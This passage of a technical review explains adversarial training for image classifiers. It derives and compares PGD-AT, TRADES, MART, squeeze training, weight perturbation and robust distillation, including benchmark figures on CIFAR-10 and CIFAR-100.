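# Adversarial training with more than one network: teachers, ensembles and self-distillation compared with single-network methods

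## What adversarial training is and how robustness is measured

Adversarial training teaches a classifier, usually of images, to give the right answer even when someone makes small, deliberately chosen changes to its input. At every training step, an attack computes new changes to the training images to make the network err, and the network trains on these altered images instead of the originals. The method works better than most defences that researchers have tried, but the resulting network usually makes more mistakes on ordinary images than it would have made without it. Many researchers have tried to reduce these extra mistakes, or to make small networks more robust, by using additional networks during training. For instance, a small network can learn to match the outputs of a large robust one. Other methods, such as TRADES and MART, change the loss but still train a single network. Comparing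 the two groups fairly requires understanding how the attack and the test work, and how published figures can overstate robustness.

### Adversarial examples and the limit on the change

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a fixed limit, to make a model err. *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the best-known case, in which a network labels a photograph of a panda "gibbon" after someone adds faint noise to it. The noise looks random but is computed from the network's gradients.

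A digital colour image stores three whole numbers from 0 to 255 for each pixel. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes that is the field's main test bed, the usual limit lets the attacker change each number by at most 8 in either direction. When the numbers are rescaled to the range from 0 to 1, the limit becomes 8/255, written as $\|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255$, where $\delta$ is the change to the image and the norm is the largest absolute value among its entries. The attacker may change all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by the maximum amount at once.

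Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack within a stated limit. The two are far apart for a network trained without any defence. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, one such network has a clean accuracy of 94.78% on CIFAR-10 and a robust accuracy of 0.0%.

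### Training against the worst case

The usual formulation comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They wrote training as a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y) \right]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its true label, $f_\theta$ the network with weights $\theta$, and $L$ the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the network gives the true class a low probability. The inner maximum is the attack, which holds the weights fixed and finds the allowed change to the image that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the weights to keep the loss low even under that change.

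Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so in practice an iterative attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), approximates it. One update is

$$\delta^{(k+1)} = \mathrm{proj}\left(\delta^{(k)} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\, \nabla_{\delta} L(f_\theta(x+\delta^{(k)}), y)\right)$$

The attack starts from a random change within the limit. At each step, it runs the altered image through the network and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input numbers, rather than the weights as in ordinary training. It keeps only the sign of each entry, so every number moves by the same step $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the loss. The projection then moves any number that exceeds the limit back to it. Suppose one colour value is 120 in the original image, the limit is 8, the step is 2, and the random start has moved the value to 125. If the gradient stays positive,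 the first update gives 127 and the second gives 129, which the projection returns to 128.

After several such steps, training updates the weights on the altered image as it would on any other example. Plain adversarial training of this kind, which fits the true labels on PGD examples, is called PGD-AT. It takes a lot of compute because every attack step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) puts a training step with a ten-step attack at nine times the compute of an ordinary one.

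Mądry and colleagues trained a widened residual network on CIFAR-10 using PGD examples made with seven steps of size 2 and a perturbation limit of 8. Its clean accuracy was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same network after ordinary training. Its robust accuracy was 50.0% against the seven-step attack and 45.8% against a twenty-step one. They also found that network size matters more in adversarial training than in ordinary training. Some small networks that could learn the task from clean images learned nothing useful from PGD examples and predicted the same class for every image. This difficulty led to much of the interest in robust teachers for small networks.

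### Why clean and robust accuracy pull against each other

The drop from 95.2% to 87.3% is typical. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the models on RobustBench with ordinarily trained networks of the same or a closely related design. At the 8/255 limit, the robust models' clean accuracy was on average 7.59 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10 and 17.47 points lower on CIFAR-100, a harder set with a hundred classes. The CIFAR-100 gap fell to 13.96 points when the comparison included only the ten models with an exact counterpart.

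Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, built an artificial problem in which the conflict between robustness and accuracy is unavoidable. The label $y$ is +1 or −1. One feature equals the label 95% of the time. A large number $d$ of other features are almost pure noise. Each has a mean of $\eta y$, where $\eta$ is tiny, and a standard deviation of 1. With 10,000 such features and $\eta = 0.03$, each is nearly useless alone, but their average has a standard deviation of only 0.01 and gives the right label more than 99% of the time. A classifier trained for clean accuracy will therefore rely on the average.

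If an attacker shifts every feature by $2\eta$, or 0.06, each weak feature's mean moves from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$, the average points to the wrong class, and accuracy falls below 1%. The strong feature is either +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 cannot change its sign, and a classifier that uses it alone scores 95% with or without the attack. Tsipras and colleagues proved that in this setting any classifier with a clean error rate of at most $\delta$ has robust accuracy of at most $19\delta$. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy. More data does not remove this limit, because it comes from the distribution.

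Researchers disagree about whether photographs resemble this problem. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, found that the classes in real image sets are well separated, and proved that a classifier whose output changes slowly around each image could then be both accurate and robust. They blamed the observed trade-off on current training methods, which either fail to produce such slow change or generalise poorly. But a good classifier can exist without being learnable from the available data. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves this for a family of problems, also constructed, where a perfectly robust classifier always exists and a learning algorithm can always reach 100% clean accuracy, yet every learning algorithm averages less than 51% robust accuracy. Better training methods may therefore be able to shrink the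 trade-off on images, but these results do not establish by how much.

In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, the paper that introduced TRADES, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) split robust error into natural error and boundary error. Natural error consists of mistakes on unaltered inputs. Boundary error covers inputs that the network gets right but that an allowed change can push across a decision boundary. A method can gain robust accuracy by reducing either.

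Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 also has a ceiling, because some attacked images no longer fit their original label. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the attacked images that fooled their best network, and estimated that roughly 10% of attacked images no longer fit their label even to a human. When they extrapolated from many training runs, robust accuracy also levelled off near 90%.

### Robust overfitting

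In ordinary deep learning, longer training rarely harms test accuracy, but in adversarial training it can reduce robust test accuracy even as the robust loss on the training set keeps falling. This is called robust overfitting. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that their network's robust test accuracy on CIFAR-10 peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training. On CIFAR-100 it fell from 28.1% to 21.4%. Robust overfitting cannot be detected from clean accuracy, which keeps rising on both the training and the test set, as Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) point out in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*.

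The simplest remedy is to stop early or keep the best checkpoint. Rice and colleagues showed that PGD-AT with early stopping matched the robust accuracy then on record for TRADES, and they argued that early stopping alone could match nearly all the gains reported for newer algorithms over PGD-AT. Comparing a new method's best checkpoint with a baseline's last one is close to worthless, because on CIFAR-10 the choice of checkpoint alone makes a difference of eight points, more than the gain reported for most of the methods. Careful papers report both checkpoints, and Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, use the difference between them to measure robust overfitting. The images used to select the best checkpoint also matter. Rice and colleagues selected checkpoints by test accuracy, which makes the reported figure slightly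 optimistic, whereas Rebuffi and colleagues set aside 1,024 images for selection.

### Why PGD accuracy can mislead

Robust accuracy measured with any one attack is an upper estimate, because an attack such as PGD may miss adversarial examples that exist. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced such failures to two main causes. One is the fixed step size, which suits some networks and not others. The other is the cross-entropy loss. When a network gives the true class a probability very close to 1, every term in the gradient of this loss is close to zero, and the computer may round it to exactly zero. PGD then leaves the image unchanged, because the sign of zero is zero. This can happen simply because the network has large logits, the raw class scores that it converts into probabilities. Multiplying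 all the logits by 1,000 can therefore disable PGD without changing any of the network's decisions or making it more robust.

Croce and Hein's answer was AutoAttack (AA), a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune:

- a version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss that starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls;
- the same procedure on a loss built from a ratio of differences between logits, so that their overall scale cancels out;
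- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the decision;
- Square Attack, a random search that sees only the network's output scores and uses no gradients.

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 published models without random components. In all but one case, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and in 13 cases it was lower by more than 10 points. One CIFAR-10 model kept 89.48% accuracy under the first attack and 0.00% under the full set. Less extreme cases are more worrying for anyone who ranks methods. Under the first attack, a network trained with a replacement for the cross-entropy loss scored 57.07%, and the early-stopped PGD-AT network of Rice and colleagues scored 57.00%. Under AutoAttack, they scored 43.48% and 53.42% respectively.

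AutoAttack remains the standard test, though it too gives only an upper estimate of robust accuracy. RobustBench lists one model with 71.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. Its accuracy fell to 64.20% when testers also attacked it with adversarial examples made on the network it was derived from. Adversarial examples often transfer between networks in this way, which matters for any defence made of several networks.

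### The usual image sets and networks

Most of the experiments use three image datasets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have 10 and 100 classes, and each holds 50,000 training and 10,000 test images of 32 by 32 pixels. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes and images of 64 by 64 pixels. Among the networks, MobileNet-V2, designed for phones, has a few million weights, and ResNet-18 has about 11 million. The two numbers in a WideResNet (WRN) name give its depth and width. WRN-28-10 has 36 million weights and WRN-70-16 has 267 million. The small networks are usually the students and the WideResNets the teachers.

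Small networks typically have modest robust accuracy. In *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025), a ResNet-18 trained with the best of four baselines, which included PGD-AT, TRADES and MART, reached an AA accuracy of about 48% on CIFAR-10 and 24% on CIFAR-100. The RobustBench record for CIFAR-10 is 73.71%, with 93.68% clean accuracy, from a far larger network trained with 300 million synthetic images. The RobustBench leader for CIFAR-100 has 42.66% robust and 75.22% clean accuracy.

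### Knowledge distillation

The most common way to use a second network is knowledge distillation, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, developed for ordinary classifiers. One network, the teacher, supplies targets, and another, the student, learns to match them. A network turns its logits $z_i$ into probabilities with the softmax function,

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

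where the temperature $T$ is normally 1. Suppose a teacher looks at a picture of a cat and produces logits of 6 for cat, 4 for dog and 0 for truck. At $T=1$ the probabilities are 0.879, 0.119 and 0.002. At $T=4$ they are 0.547, 0.331 and 0.122. The order is the same, but the second distribution has higher entropy, a measure of how spread out a prediction is: 0.95 against 0.38.

Either distribution can serve as a soft label, a target that spreads probability over the classes. The true label puts everything on "cat" and carries no hint that a cat resembles a dog more than a truck. Take a student with logits of 6, 0 and 4, which gives "cat" the same 0.879 but has dog and truck the wrong way round. Judged by the true label alone, this student is exactly as good as the teacher. The KL divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, exposes the difference:

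$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

If $p$ is the teacher's probabilities at $T=1$ and $q$ is the student's, it comes to 0.467, where zero would be a perfect match. Raising the temperature also shrinks the gradients by a factor of about $1/T^2$, so Hinton and colleagues multiply the soft-label loss by $T^2$ when they combine it with the loss on true labels.

On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a small student network made 146 test errors when it learned only from true labels and 74 when it also matched the soft labels of a larger teacher network. The teacher made 67. Adversarial distillation applies the same idea to altered inputs, so that the student also copies the teacher's behaviour under attack.

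### Three questions to put to every method

Methods differ in how many networks must be trained, how many must be in memory together during training, and how many run when the finished classifier is in use. For PGD-AT, each number is one.

The number of networks trained, the number held in memory during training and the number run afterwards can differ widely. In a speech-recognition experiment, Hinton and colleagues trained ten networks and distilled them into an eleventh, which kept most of the ensemble's gain in accuracy and could be run alone. If the training inputs never change, the teachers can label them once and be removed from memory before the student is trained. Adversarial training creates new altered images at every step, so a teacher that has to label them must stay loaded throughout. If the attack also uses the teacher's gradients, each attack step takes more computation. A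 running average of a network's own weights requires memory for a second copy, but that copy isn't trained separately.

Training compute is harder to compare when a method uses a published teacher. A researcher who downloads a robust WideResNet doesn't have to train it, and many papers leave its training out of the compute they report. A single-network baseline trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 benefits from neither that compute nor the millions of extra images sometimes used to train the teacher.

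## TRADES and MART: two loss terms, one network

TRADES and MART are the usual single-network baselines for methods that train with more than one network. Both pass the clean image and its attacked version through the same weights and add a KL divergence between the two outputs to the loss. The clean output works much like a soft label for the attacked image, so the two methods resemble distillation from a network to itself. Like PGD-AT, each method trains a single network, keeps only that network in memory, and runs only that network after training.

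### From the split of robust error to the TRADES loss

Zhang and colleagues derived TRADES for two classes. The label $y$ is +1 or −1, and the network gives each input a score $f(x)$ whose sign is the predicted class. Natural error and boundary error never count the same input, so together they make up robust error:

$$R_{\text{rob}}(f) = R_{\text{nat}}(f) + R_{\text{bdy}}(f)$$

Gradient descent cannot minimise a count of mistakes, so each term needs a smooth substitute. For natural error this is an ordinary classification loss $\phi(f(x)\,y)$, which is large when score and label disagree. For boundary error, Zhang and colleagues used the fact that $f(x)$ and $f(x')$ have opposite signs when the altered input $x'$ lands across the decision boundary. Their product is then negative, whatever the label. The same smooth loss, applied to the product, gives the second term:

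$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}\left[\phi(f(x)\,y) + \max_{x'} \phi\big(f(x)f(x')/\lambda\big)\right]$$

They proved that two terms of this kind, the first passed through a fixed function, bound how far robust error exceeds the lowest possible natural error. They also proved that no tighter bound of this form holds for every distribution. The proofs cover two classes only. The extension to more classes is a heuristic, which papers usually write as

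$$L_{\text{TRADES}} = \mathrm{CE}(f(x), y) + \beta \max_{x'} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big)$$

where CE is the cross-entropy loss, $f$ now gives a probability for each class, and $\beta$ plays the part of $1/\lambda$.

To find the inner maximum, TRADES uses an attack that increases the KL divergence instead of the cross-entropy used in PGD-AT, so the attack doesn't need the label. It can't start from the clean image, because the two outputs are identical there and the divergence is at its minimum of zero, where its gradient is also zero. TRADES therefore adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 before taking the usual signed steps and projections, ten of them in the CIFAR-10 experiments. It then updates the weights on both loss terms.

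### What the TRADES weight trades away

An example from Zhang and colleagues shows the two extremes of $\beta$. Inputs lie on a line from 0 to 1, divided into strips as wide as the attacker's limit, and the class alternates from strip to strip. A classifier that labels every strip correctly makes no errors on clean inputs, but an attacker can push any input into the next strip, so its robust accuracy is zero. A classifier that always predicts "positive" is right half the time, with or without an attack. TRADES tends towards the first classifier as $\beta$ approaches zero and towards the second as $\beta$ grows.

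On CIFAR-10 the exchange is less drastic. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 at ten values of $\beta$ and tested each network with 20-step PGD. Six of the ten show the pattern:

| $\beta$ | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy, PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 |
| 0.4 | 87.91 | 41.50 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 |
| 2 | 85.22 | 48.22 |
| 3 | 83.82 | 49.67 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 |

Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises robust accuracy by 18.2. Going from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by another 5.3 points and raises robust accuracy by 6.0, but the last step, from 4 to 5, loses 1.2 points of clean accuracy and adds only 0.4 points of robust accuracy. Most papers run TRADES at $\beta=6$, in this range of small robust gains and larger clean losses. A new method with three points more clean accuracy than that baseline and two points less robust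 accuracy may therefore be no better than TRADES with a smaller $\beta$.

### MART and the inputs a network already gets wrong

PGD-AT attacks every training image, including those that the network misclassifies without any attack. Zou, Wang and colleagues, in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, introduced MART in 2020 on the observation that an adversarial example, strictly speaking, exists only for an input that the network first gets right. They found that the way training treats the misclassified inputs has a large effect on final robustness, and that the choice of loss for them matters much more than the choice of attack. Their loss is

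$$L_{\text{MART}} = \mathrm{BCE}(f(x'), y) + \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big)\,\big(1 - p_y(x)\big)$$

where $p_k(x)$ is the probability that the network gives to class $k$. The first term, boosted cross-entropy, is

$$\mathrm{BCE}(f(x'), y) = -\ln p_y(x') - \ln\Big(1 - \max_{k \neq y} p_k(x')\Big)$$

The first part of MART's boosted cross-entropy is the ordinary cross-entropy on the attacked image. The second part penalises the probability of the most likely wrong class. If the true class has probability 0.4 and a single wrong class has the other 0.6, the second part is 0.92. If six wrong classes have 0.1 each instead, it is only 0.11, because none of them is close to the true class in probability.

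The factor $1 - p_y(x)$ gives the KL term little weight when the network confidently classifies the clean image correctly, and almost its full weight when the clean prediction is badly wrong. Unlike TRADES, MART applies its classification loss to the attacked image instead of the clean one. It generates the attacked image with ordinary PGD.

### A worked example

Take two classes and an image whose true class has probability 0.8 when clean and 0.4 under attack. The KL divergence between the two outputs is

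$$0.8 \ln\frac{0.8}{0.4} + 0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{0.6} = 0.335$$

With the usual weight of 6, the TRADES loss is $-\ln 0.8 + 6 \times 0.335 = 0.22 + 2.01 = 2.23$. For MART, the strongest wrong class has probability 0.6, so both parts of the boosted cross-entropy equal $-\ln 0.4$ and add up to 1.83. With MART's usual weight of 5, the KL term adds $5 \times 0.335 \times 0.2 = 0.33$, for a total of 2.17.

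The two losses are nearly equal here but differ on other images. The table adds an image that the network still classifies correctly by a wide margin under attack, and one that it misclassifies even when clean. The "push" columns give the size of the loss's derivative with respect to the attacked image's true-class logit, which measures how strongly a training step acts to raise that logit.

| True-class probability, clean → attacked | TRADES loss | MART loss | TRADES push | MART push |
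|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 → 0.70 | 1.25 | 0.76 | 1.50 | 0.66 |
| 0.80 → 0.40 | 2.23 | 2.17 | 2.40 | 1.60 |
| 0.30 → 0.10 | 2.13 | 5.14 | 1.20 | 2.50 |

The TRADES push is largest for the image that flips under attack and half as large for the one that was already misclassified. TRADES uses the clean output as the target for the attacked output. In the last row that target is wrong, so the KL term only raises the true label's probability under attack from 0.10 towards 0.30. Any further increase has to come from the clean cross-entropy term. MART's push keeps rising through the last row because its main term fits the true label whatever the clean output is, and the multiplier on its KL term grows from 1 in the second row to 3.5 in the third.

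MART keeps attacks on images that the network already misclassifies. *A3T*, a later paper on overfitting in adversarial training, attributes part of the overfitting to these attacks, because they make hard images even harder and fitting them distorts the decision boundary.

The example also shows how TRADES differs from ordinary distillation, where the teacher's output is fixed. In TRADES, the gradient of the KL term flows through both the clean and the attacked output. For the image in the second row, the label pushes the clean true-class logit up with a strength of 0.2, and the KL term pushes it down with a strength of 1.72. At $\beta=1$ the downward push would be only 0.29. The net effect is milder than these figures suggest, because the two outputs share weights and raising the attacked output usually raises the clean one too. The downward push is still a plausible source of the lost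 clean accuracy. Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024), in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, found that the gradients of the classification and matching terms point in opposing directions in many layers of a TRADES network. They attribute this to the pull of the clean output towards the attacked one, and tested an asymmetric TRADES that blocks it.

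### Reported gains and later reruns

When TRADES was published, its gain in robustness looked large. With $\beta=6$, Zhang and colleagues' WRN-34-10 reached 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.61% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD. Mądry and colleagues' network reached 87.30% and 47.04% in the same test. An entry based on TRADES also won the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, which had about 2,000 submissions.

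Rice and colleagues showed that much of that lead disappeared once PGD-AT also used early stopping. In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, Wu, Xia and Wang (2020) compared each method's best checkpoint and found TRADES half a point ahead of PGD-AT under AutoAttack. The table compares their figures with reruns by Waseda and colleagues and by Li, Guo and colleagues (2022), who averaged seven runs per method in *Squeeze Training for Adversarial Robustness*. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then AutoAttack accuracy, on CIFAR-10.

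| Source and network | PGD-AT | TRADES | MART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, WRN-34-10 | 86.07 / 52.60 | 84.65 / 53.08 | 84.17 / 51.10 |
| Waseda and colleagues, WRN-34-10 | 86.06 / 46.26 | 84.33 / 51.75 | 86.10 / 49.11 |
| Li and colleagues, ResNet-18 | 82.78 / 47.63 | 82.41 / 49.37 | 80.70 / 47.49 |
| Waseda and colleagues, ResNet-18 | 83.77 / 42.42 | 81.25 / 48.54 | 82.15 / 47.83 |

TRADES has higher AA accuracy than MART in every row, by 0.7 to 2.6 points. The results for clean accuracy are mixed, with MART ahead in both of Waseda and colleagues' comparisons and behind in the other two. The gain over PGD-AT is even less certain. On WRN-34-10, TRADES is ahead of PGD-AT by either 0.5 or 5.5 points, and the two figures differ almost entirely because the PGD-AT baselines differ. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* points out that even the published code for the two methods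 differs in details such as weight decay.

On CIFAR-100, whether TRADES or MART has the higher AA accuracy depends on the network. With ResNet-18, MART scores higher, 25.13% against 24.71% in Li and colleagues' runs and 26.04% against 23.60% in Waseda and colleagues'. With WRN-34-10, TRADES scores higher in Waseda and colleagues' runs, 26.88% against 24.89%.

Wu and colleagues report 58.56% accuracy for MART under 20-step PGD, more than two points above TRADES, but MART trails TRADES by two points under AutoAttack. In Li and colleagues' ResNet-18 experiments, replacing the cross-entropy in a 100-step attack with a loss based on the difference between logits lowered MART's accuracy from 53.58% to 49.35%, and that of TRADES only from 52.47% to 50.43%. So a good part of MART's apparent advantage is resistance to attacks that use cross-entropy. When Li and colleagues used different losses for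 the training attack and the weight update in their own method, accuracy rose under PGD and fell under stronger attacks. MART also uses different losses for these two steps, which may explain its similar results.

### Squeeze training

The TRADES attack ignores the label and looks for a change that moves the network's output away from its output on the clean image. Sometimes that change makes the network *more* confident in the right answer. Li and colleagues call the resulting images collaborative examples. In a TRADES run on CIFAR-10, they made up less than half of what the attack produced, and their share fell as training went on. Li and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 on clean images with an added loss term that matched its outputs on collaborative examples to its outputs on the clean images. The network gained substantial robustness to PGD, though less than TRADES gives, without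 training on any deliberately adversarial images.

Squeeze training uses both kinds of image at once:

$$L_{\text{ST}} = \mathrm{CE}(f(x), y) + \beta \max_{x',\,x''} \ell\big(f(x'), f(x'')\big), \qquad p_y(x') \ge p_y(x) \ge p_y(x'')$$

Here $x'$ is the collaborative example, $x''$ the adversarial one, and $\ell$ the average of the KL divergences in the two directions. The search starts from two slightly noisy copies of the clean image. At each step it compares the clean image and the two copies, takes the one with the highest classification loss as adversarial and the one with the lowest as collaborative, and moves both to widen the gap between their outputs. The weight update then narrows the gap. The clean output does not appear directly in the matching term, so the term does not pull it straight towards the attacked output, as the TRADES term does.

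On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, squeeze training reached 83.10% clean and 50.50% AA accuracy, against 82.41% and 49.37% for TRADES. The difference in AA accuracy is many times the uncertainty over seven runs. Li and colleagues also varied $\beta$ for both methods, and squeeze training gave better combinations of clean and robust accuracy along the curve, so the gain is not just a different point on the same trade-off. The gain in AA accuracy was smaller on a larger network, WRN-34-10, where squeeze training reached 53.54% and TRADES 52.94%.

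### Adversarial weight perturbation

Wu and colleagues left the loss alone and changed the weights at which training computes its gradient. They had noticed that as robust overfitting sets in, the loss becomes more sensitive to small changes in the weights. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) trains against the worst such change:

$$\min_w \max_{v} \; \rho(w+v), \qquad \|v_l\| \le \gamma \|w_l\| \text{ for every layer } l$$

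where $\rho$ is the adversarial loss over the training images, $w$ the weights and $v$ the change to them. For each batch, training first makes adversarial examples as usual. It then takes one gradient step on the weights in the direction that *raises* the loss over the whole batch, within a limit of about half a per cent of each layer's size. At these worsened weights it computes the ordinary gradient that lowers the loss, applies the update, and finally subtracts $v$ again. All this adds about 8% to training time.

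Implementations usually compute $v$ with a temporary copy of the weights. The copy restarts from the current weights at every batch and supplies no targets, so AWP remains a single-network method, though it needs extra memory.

AWP's gains are larger than those from changing the loss. On WRN-34-10, it raised AA accuracy from 52.60% to 54.04% for PGD-AT, from 53.08% to 56.17% for TRADES and from 51.10% to 54.23% for MART. Clean accuracy fell by half a point for PGD-AT and rose slightly for the other two. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) attributes the benefit mainly to less robust overfitting, and finds that large perturbations reduce robustness because the network uses capacity to resist them. Wu and colleagues' CIFAR-100 results with a ResNet-18 variant fit the first claim, but reduced overfitting does not explain the whole benefit. Accuracy under PGD fell from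 27.22% at the best checkpoint to 20.82% at the last with plain adversarial training, but only from 30.71% to 30.28% with AWP. AWP also improved the best checkpoint by 3.5 points, which early stopping alone would not have done.

AWP can also be combined with squeeze training, which together reached 82.53% clean and 51.23% AA accuracy on ResNet-18, about a point more on each than TRADES with AWP. Extra images helped more than either method. Li and colleagues list a WRN-28-10 trained with 500,000 additional unlabelled images at 89.66% clean and 59.54% AA accuracy, and squeeze training raised this to 90.40% and 60.75%. A separately trained network first had to predict labels for those images, so strictly these are not single-network results.

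Without extra data, a smaller attack limit during training can recover much of the clean accuracy. Waseda and colleagues trained TRADES with AWP at several limits and tested every network at 8/255. The WRN-34-10 trained at 8/255 had 84.88% clean and 55.35% AA accuracy. Training at 5/255 gave 87.76% and 52.63%, both higher than the 84.33% and 51.75% of their plain TRADES network. A multi-network method that beats plain TRADES on both measures may therefore still do worse than a well-trained single network.

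## Learning from one robust teacher

In adversarial distillation, a larger network that is already robust (the teacher) supplies the soft labels for training a smaller one (the student). TRADES instead takes these labels from the network's own output on clean images. With a teacher, the small network might become more robust than it would by training alone. The teacher's weights usually stay fixed during training, and only the student is used afterward. The methods differ in which loss the attack maximizes, which version of the image the teacher receives, and which output the student is trained to match.

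### Defensive distillation and why it failed

The earliest attempt to gain robustness from distillation used neither a robust teacher nor attacked images. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, introduced defensive distillation, which distills an ordinary network at a high temperature into a second network of the same design. On one network, it cut an attack's success rate from 95% to less than 0.5%. They attributed the gain to a reduction, by a factor of $10^{30}$, in the gradients that the attack follows.

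Such small gradients stop an attack from finding adversarial examples, but the examples still exist. A student that trains at a high temperature learns very large logits to offset the division by the temperature. When the temperature is set back to 1 after training, these logits make the attack fail, just as they can make PGD fail. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, scaled the logits back down and made two other minor changes to a standard attack. On MNIST, the distilled network was then no harder to fool than an unprotected one. The modified attack made it predict a class of the attacker's choice for 96.4% of images, while changing 4.7% of the pixels on average.

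Distilling from a robust teacher on clean images alone can produce a robust student, but not reliably, because matching the teacher on those images does not determine how the student behaves between them. Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, trained students this way and tested them on CIFAR-10 with 20-step PGD. Students of an ordinary ResNet-18 had 0.0% robust accuracy. When the teacher was an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with 44.46% robust accuracy, a MobileNet-V2 student reached 38.21%. But when the teacher was a WideResNet trained with TRADES, with 56.61%, the same kind of student reached only 21.69%. On CIFAR-100, a WideResNet teacher with 28.36% produced a student with only 1.30%.

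### ARD puts the attack inside the distillation loss

Goldblum and colleagues' remedy, Adversarially Robust Distillation (ARD), attacks the student during training and asks it to reproduce the teacher's clean output anyway. With $S$ and $T$ for the output probabilities of student and teacher, and $z$ for any image within the attacker's limit, the loss is

$$L_{\text{ARD}} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(S(x), y) + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x)\,\|\,S(x')\big), \qquad x' = \arg\max_{z}\, \mathrm{CE}(S(z), y)$$

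Each training step runs ten-step PGD on the student, using the true label, and then moves the student's output on the attacked image towards the teacher's output on the clean one. Goldblum and colleagues usually set $\alpha$ to 1, which removes the first term. They computed the KL term at a temperature of 30 on CIFAR-10 and 5 on CIFAR-100, and multiplied it by the temperature squared, as is usual. Since the teacher receives only clean images, its outputs can be stored in advance, although random crops and flips require a separate output for each version of an image.

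Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, worked out how this target differs from a true label. At a temperature of 1, the gradient of the KL term with respect to each student logit is the student's probability minus the teacher's. Suppose there are two classes, and the teacher gives the true class a probability of 0.8 on the clean image while the student gives it 0.4 under attack. The true label would push the student's true-class logit up with a strength of 0.6, and the teacher's label would push it up with a strength of 0.4. If the student later reaches 0.9 under attack, the true label still pushes the logit up, but the teacher's label pushes it down. The KL term is smallest when the gap between the two logits is $\ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$, whereas the loss on true labels keeps falling as the gap grows without limit.

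With a WideResNet trained with TRADES as the teacher, ARD gave a MobileNet-V2 82.63% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 50.42% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD. Plain adversarial training gave the same network 80.50% and 46.90%. On CIFAR-100, ARD raised robust accuracy from 22.80% to 27.64%, close to the teacher's 28.36%, and clean accuracy stayed about the same.

Students sometimes did better than their teachers. Distilling the adversarially trained ResNet-18 into another ResNet-18 raised robust accuracy from 44.46% to 51.21%. But that teacher was weak, with a clean accuracy of 76.54%, lower than that of the much smaller MobileNet-V2. *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation* (Zi, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) reports that a ResNet-18 trained with PGD-AT reached 83.38% clean accuracy and 49.11% under a similar attack. Most of the apparent gain from a teacher of the same size could therefore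 be due to the weak baseline.

Attacking the student also accounts for much of ARD's robustness. With a non-robust ResNet-18 as the teacher, ARD still gave the MobileNet-V2 student 44.61% robust accuracy, 2.3 points less than plain adversarial training did.

Later reruns found that ARD made ResNet-18 little or no more robust on CIFAR-10. In Zi and colleagues' runs, ARD reached 49.19% AA accuracy and TRADES 49.23%. *DARD* (Zou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which used a ResNet-56 as the teacher, reported 45.78% for ARD and 46.63% for PGD-AT. ARD had higher clean accuracy in both comparisons, by 2.0 and 2.7 points. The teacher helped more on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset, where Zi and colleagues found that ARD beat TRADES on ResNet-18 by 5.4 points of clean accuracy and 1.7 points of AA accuracy.

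### RSLAD drops the true label

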